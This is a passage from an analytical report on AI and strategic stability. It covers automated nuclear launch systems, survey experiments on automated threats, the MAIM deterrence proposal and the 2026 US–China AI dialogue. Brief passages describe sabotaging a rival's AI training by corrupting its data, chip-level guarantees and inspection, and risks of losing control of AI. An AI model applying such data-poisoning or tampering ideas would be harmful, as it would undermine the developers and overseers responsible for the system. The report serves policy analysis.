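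The comparison is imperfect because Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and being weak in conventional war is different from being unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz also expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be tempted by automation. But Pakistan has endorsed human control and urged every nuclear power to do the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. North Korea has made no such commitment, but neither has Israel.

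China fits the theory least well. Its nuclear force has long been smaller and more exposed than that of the United States, but its visible response has been to build silos and warheads. A state that fears a disarming strike can take these older measures without having to trust new software.

Some of the same cases also fit Horowitz's expectation that autocrats will find automation attractive because they worry that soldiers might disobey an order to launch. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, and with only nine nuclear powers, researchers cannot easily separate the effects of fearing a foreign attack from those of fearing disloyal officers.

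In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own automated response system because new weapons would leave leaders too little time to react. Their reasoning gives some support to Horowitz's argument, but the US government has kept its commitment to human control. Horowitz calls the link between insecurity and automation an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

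### Threatening to let a computer decide

An automated launch system could also intimidate an adversary. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows that he alone can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether giving a computer control of a nuclear launch would have a similar effect.

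Participants in their experiments read that Russia, still led by Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Intelligence agencies had confirmed the order in both versions and, in the automated one, that the system was on.

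The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament (MPs). Members of the public each read one of the two versions, while MPs read both in random order. For the second and third samples, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of automation compared with the same threat under Putin's control.

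| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

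Automation made the threat both more believable and more effective only in the first sample. Schwartz and Horowitz report both effects in the introduction to their 2026 article without mentioning this limitation there.

The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy, but it depends on few people, since nine per cent of 117 is about ten MPs. Automation made a difference of only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale of support. If it had no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4 per cent of the time. The result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes, so it is suggestive at best.

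Automation also mattered less to MPs than the nuclear threat. They first read a version in which Putin only warned NATO to stay away. Adding an explicit nuclear threat under his control changed their support by 0.39 points, about twice the additional effect of automating the threat.

MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer once the crisis begins. MPs might also have found it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

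A survey cannot show whether the tactic would work on a government. The participants knew that the system was on, whereas Putin would have to prove it without revealing how to switch it off. They also did not have to choose between abandoning an ally and risking a city to defend that ally. The experiments did not test whether a leader would give up control, and Horowitz notes elsewhere that leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis. Under the rule in this scenario, a false radar reading could start a nuclear war that Putin had not chosen.

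### Fear of hacked command systems

A government facing such a threat might try to disable the launch system before it could fire. Nuclear powers also fear that an enemy could disable their ordinary command systems, and AI that finds software flaws makes this fear more plausible. An attacker might block a launch order, blind an early-warning system or insert a false warning. Horowitz adds that someone could tamper with the data used to train warning software.

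The public evidence covers only parts of this danger. Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel used to sabotage an Iranian nuclear facility, reached computers that were not connected to the internet, so isolating a system is not enough to protect it. But Stuxnet did not need modern AI, and its target was a uranium plant rather than a missile force.

War games offer some evidence about what people would do with such access. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran games with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom had a secret way into a rival's nuclear command system, and many of those used it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with access launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. They don't give the rate for groups without access, so these figures alone don't show that access caused the attacks.

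In September 2026, Daryl Kimball, an arms-control advocate, warned in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI systems able to act on their own and improve themselves would increase the danger of catastrophe. His warning is a forecast, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to break into a nuclear power's launch system.

An attacker would also find it hard to rely on such a break-in. If launch orders could travel by five independent routes and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five would be 59 per cent. Testing the attack beforehand might reveal the break-in to the defender.

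A defender that finds no intruder in its command networks cannot be sure there is none. Leaders who doubt that their orders would get through might let junior officers launch without orders. Automation could make this worse by giving an enemy more software to attack. Cutting communications would also meet one of the conditions under which a system like Perimeter passes launch authority to the bunker.

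### What promises of human control can do

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement commits the two main competitors in AI to the same principle, but it mentions only the decision itself. The American commitment of 2022, which Britain and France shared and the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, also covers the steps that inform a decision.

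Russia did not join the statement. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important limit on military AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they had no clear legal definition. It later told a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement played a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In most accounts of Perimeter, an officer makes the final launch decision, which would satisfy this wording.

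A fully automatic system like the one in the experiments would break these promises, so the promises may at least discourage leaders from announcing one. But according to the Arms Control Association, the pledges have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement. Outsiders also cannot see how much a weapon's software does by itself.

The promises don't address what China and Russia fear most about a disarming strike, which is that American sensors and weapons could destroy their missiles, whether a president or a machine ordered the attack. The promises also don't cover the conventional weapons and decision-support software that concern SIPRI's researchers.

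Horowitz, who directs the Perry World House research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would share information about autonomous systems in the field and tell each other about accidents. If an American underwater drone malfunctioned and entered waters where Russia hides its missile submarines, a prompt call could help keep the Russians from treating it as an attack.

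Russia might suspect that the explanation was a lie, and sharing information could reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival improve its own AI. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He thinks the easiest first step would be for governments to share methods that make systems safer without making them more capable, but he says it is unclear how this would work technically.

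Kimball wants nuclear powers to build automatic barriers into command systems to stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use, and to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those plans would do more to reduce the danger of a false alarm, but a government that plans to launch on warning because it doubts its missiles would survive an attack has little reason to agree. Horowitz sees a similar obstacle to agreements on human control, which the least secure states may be the least willing to sign. Geist and Lohn propose keeping fast-arriving weapons away from a rival's borders, which would address that insecurity more directly by giving the rival more warning.

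## Threats to attack a rival's AI projects

A state that fears what a rival's AI might produce could attack the AI project itself, before any weapon exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could help keep the peace. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance through superintelligence, none would gain much by trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other. Critics mostly agree that governments might be tempted to attack each other's AI projects, but doubt the threat would stop a determined rival.

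### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of steps. Spies first find out what a rival is building and where. Hackers or insiders can then secretly sabotage an AI model's training, for example by corrupting its data. If that fails, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and then bomb the data centre. The last step is a wider conflict that threatens things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder attack was enough.

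*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like MAIM may be the default, but says it can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. For stability, Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments should agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes minor sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, and let inspectors in. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also asks states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

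The last condition reverses McNamara's reasoning about missiles. He welcomed Soviet weapons that could survive an attack, whereas MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. But a company that protects its models from criminals also makes them harder for a foreign government to sabotage.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It has elements of both. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage and recommend ways to make those threats less dangerous, though they say they do not advocate attacks.

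### When a lagging state would attack

The argument for MAIM starts from the commitment problem. A country close to superintelligence could promise to use it only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy later has a reason to attack now. (Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, but in the terms used here it is preventive.)

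Suppose a lagging state would lose *L* if its rival's project succeeded, and puts the chance of that at *q*. Attacking would stop the project with probability *r*, but the state would lose *C* by attacking, whether or not the attack worked. The state's expected loss is *q* × *L* if it waits and *C* + (1 − *r*) × *q* × *L* if it attacks, so attacking is better when *C* is less than *r* × *q* × *L*. The table shows the highest *C* the state would accept when *L* is 100.

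| Chance that the rival succeeds (*q*) | Attack works 20% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| 80% | 16 | 40 | 64 |

Suppose a rival's success in AI would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. A state that thinks the rival has a 20 per cent chance of success will accept up to 10 units of harm from attacking, while one that puts the chance at 80 per cent will accept up to 40. If attacking would do 25 units of harm, the decision depends on the state's estimate of the rival's chances, even if that estimate is wrong.

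The leading state has a reason to play down its progress, so its rival will discount what it says. AI companies have a reason to play up theirs, because they need investors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of thinking). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026". An intelligence officer in Beijing could cite these remarks as evidence for a high *q*. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such statements and argue that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

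An attacker's expected loss includes the risk that the attack leads to war. If a cyberattack itself causes the attacker a loss of 5 but has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that would add a loss of 200, the expected loss from attacking is 25. A state that expected the attack to work half the time would then attack only if it put the rival's chance of success above 50 per cent.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

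Pruet and colleagues examine a similar case in their paper for OpenAI. One nation leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits grow gradually with computing power, the lagging nation would lose by attacking and could accept the result of waiting. If the benefits come abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller loss.

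In the inequality, gradual progress lowers *L*, since a small lead does limited harm. It also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose *L* is 100, the rival has a 50 per cent chance of success, and an attack works half the time but causes the attacker a loss of 20. Attacking now would prevent an average loss of 25, for a net gain of 5. If the state could instead wait a year and learn for certain whether the project would succeed, it would attack only in the half of cases where it needed to. Each attack would bring an average net gain of 30, so waiting would be worth 15 on average. But if an attack had only a 20 per cent chance of working by then, waiting would be worth nothing, and the state would do better to attack now on weak evidence.

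Even steady growth in computing could lead to sudden military gains. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning software facing a trap, such as a rearrangement of supplies that looks good until several decisions later. If the trap closes on the tenth move, a program that searches nine moves ahead will miss it, while one that searches ten will avoid it and could set the same trap for an enemy. They also describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity. A lead in cybersecurity could help a state protect its AI project from hackers, which would give its rival a reason to attack before the protection was in place.

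Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Nobody has observed this, and there is also disagreement about whether even a large lead would permit a disarming strike.

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that more than half the participants thought technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey is three years old, and it asked about technology in general rather than one country's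 lead over another. But if government advisers hold similar views, they will treat abrupt gains as a serious possibility.

Pruet and colleagues say that game theory can formalise their argument about whether to attack or wait, but the source they cite is a general review of game theory in defence. They don't estimate how likely an attack is, and the numbers above are only illustrations.

### Red lines that nobody can see

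*Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, and both must know where it is. MIRI considers the red line the main weakness of MAIM.

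Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Companies are also likely to hand research over to AI gradually. If AI's share of the work rose by two percentage points a month, a foreign government would have no clear reason to attack in any particular month. The government also couldn't focus only on projects meant to automate research, because a model trained to be a better programmer would probably also be better at AI research.

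Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it takes months to years. They add that states could agree on earlier red lines if inspections let them see more.

They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could automate its research without any visible change outside the building. It is also hard to know whether the vague threat has restrained attackers.

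Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress would be harder for governments to observe than the proposal assumes. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is difficult to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach very different estimates of *q* for the same project.

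Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI regards this as circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with ordinary espionage and move to inspections as they saw the danger of relying on spies. That is possible, but governments would face the greatest uncertainty before inspections began.

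### Delay or defeat

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop an AI project for long. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version of the model. Malicious software could damage the hardware, but even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware may be spread over many sites with different equipment and owners. In the war games that MIRI's analyst has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

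Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are much more exposed than this suggests. The most advanced ones need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Both sides may be right about different attacks. Suppose an attacker destroys 16 of a project's 20 equal data centres. A training run that would have taken three months on all 20 would take 15 months on the remaining four, if the project could divide the work between sites. The attacker would gain a year, but only by bombing 16 sites in the territory of a nuclear power. A hacker who spoiled one training run would take less risk but might gain only a few weeks.

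A year's delay could be valuable if the attacker used it to catch up or negotiate, but the threat of such a delay would be less useful as a deterrent. Iskander Rehman, writing with RAND colleagues, points out that a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. If sabotage works half the time, a state that carries on has an even chance of keeping its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it does not stop the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods if only the riskiest ones would provoke an attack. If the rival ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

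That belief is hard to reconcile with the stakes they describe. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, the leading country has as much reason to continue as a rival has to attack. MIRI concludes that rivals would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which would be more likely to lead to war. But it accepts that cautious leaders might give up if they thought sabotage was almost certain to succeed.

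### How sabotage could escalate

Protecting AI projects from hackers could make missile strikes on them more likely. Suppose a cyberattack costs the attacker 5 and works 20 per cent of the time, while a missile strike costs 30 and works 60 per cent of the time. If *L*, a lagging state's loss if its rival succeeds, is 100, and the state puts the rival's chance of success at 55 per cent, it would gain 6 on average from the cyberattack and 3 from the missile strike, so it would choose the cyberattack. If the rival then made its networks impossible to hack, the state would still gain 3 on average from the missile strike and might launch it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be unstable if missile strikes were the only threat left.

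Rehman and his colleagues worry that a state could attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The distinction between the race and the proposal is fair, but a government that adopted MAIM would still have to prepare attacks on its rival's data centres, and the rival could discover the preparations.

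A data centre that trains AI models may also run military software, as a Chinese think tank noted after the Iran war. If an attack meant to interrupt training also cut off that software, the victim might mistake it for the start of a larger war. SIPRI's researchers found the same problem, known as entanglement, in early-warning satellites.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Supporters of the idea point to earlier attacks on nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a dangerous technology, but the results varied. Germany never built a bomb, although it had not been close to one. North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Iran did not build any, but the United States and Israel eventually went to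 war with it, so years of sabotage had not removed their fear of its programme.

Bombing has had mixed results too. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. These cases are too few to estimate *r*, and historians still argue about what would have happened without the attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran from building a bomb. But none of the countries whose nuclear programmes came under air attack had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it. Both main competitors in AI are nuclear powers, so *C* would be far higher than it was in Iraq or Syria. That makes secret cyberattacks much more likely than air strikes.

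### Promises, limits and slower development

A leading state could make its success less frightening, and so reduce its rival's temptation to attack, by promising to share the benefits. Such a promise would be hard to make believable, but if the rival believed it enough to lower *L* from 100 to 30, the highest acceptable cost of an attack would fall from 40 to 12 (with *q* at 80 per cent and *r* at 50).

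*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the promise into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did in future. If no one could bypass this processor, a government could bind itself in a way that a treaty alone does not allow. Two states that distrusted each other could each supply one such processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors disagreed.

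Inspectors would have to catch altered chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000 at random. The chance of catching at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is less than 10 per cent for 100 devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Random testing would therefore work better against a state that was secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, than against a thief, who might need only one altered device to extract a finished model. Governments would also have to track existing chips that lack the second processor.

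Aarne and Petrie find in a simple formal model that an agreement of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that the model treats actions and outcomes as all or nothing, which leaves out the small, gradual cheating that worries MIRI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

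| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They reply that this leaves out the risks of racing, which include preventive war and losing control of the AI. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but changing one illustrates their argument. If those risks reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, A would do better to hold back as long as B did. A would still do better to race if B raced, so to hold back, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would too. Inspections could give A that confidence, and threats of sabotage might undermine it.

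Rendall and colleagues see no sign that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to concentrate on making AI safe, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. This would be an easy way to reduce the danger if they are right about China, but a serious mistake if China were hiding a large project.

MIRI would keep the threat of force but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A chip factory is far easier to monitor than a research method. This would mean losing or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI, which MIRI accepts more readily than most governments would.

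### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese text refers only to AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that the two countries agreed to discuss superintelligence, the technology that MAIM is about.

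The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. If an American data centre failed after a cyberattack by criminals, direct contact would let China deny responsibility quickly. The United States might not believe the denial, but it would have a reason to investigate before retaliating.

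Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. On his account, this goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more vaguely, as a call to keep AI under human control.

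Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, while Xi asked for closer coordination on security risks. Officials still had to settle how the incident channel would work. The two sides promised a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. The phrase seems to mean good relations in general rather than the absence of reasons to strike first.

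Days before the summit, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls are a milder way than sabotage to slow a rival's AI. They may make American officials less afraid of a Chinese breakthrough, but they also give Chinese officials less hope of catching up, which could make them more afraid of an American one.

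None of the announced measures limits AI development, opens a data centre to inspectors or rules out sabotage. The plan to exchange testing methods comes closest to addressing the uncertainty about *q*, because experts who use the same tests could at least compare results. Each government would still have to decide whether to show the other its best model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
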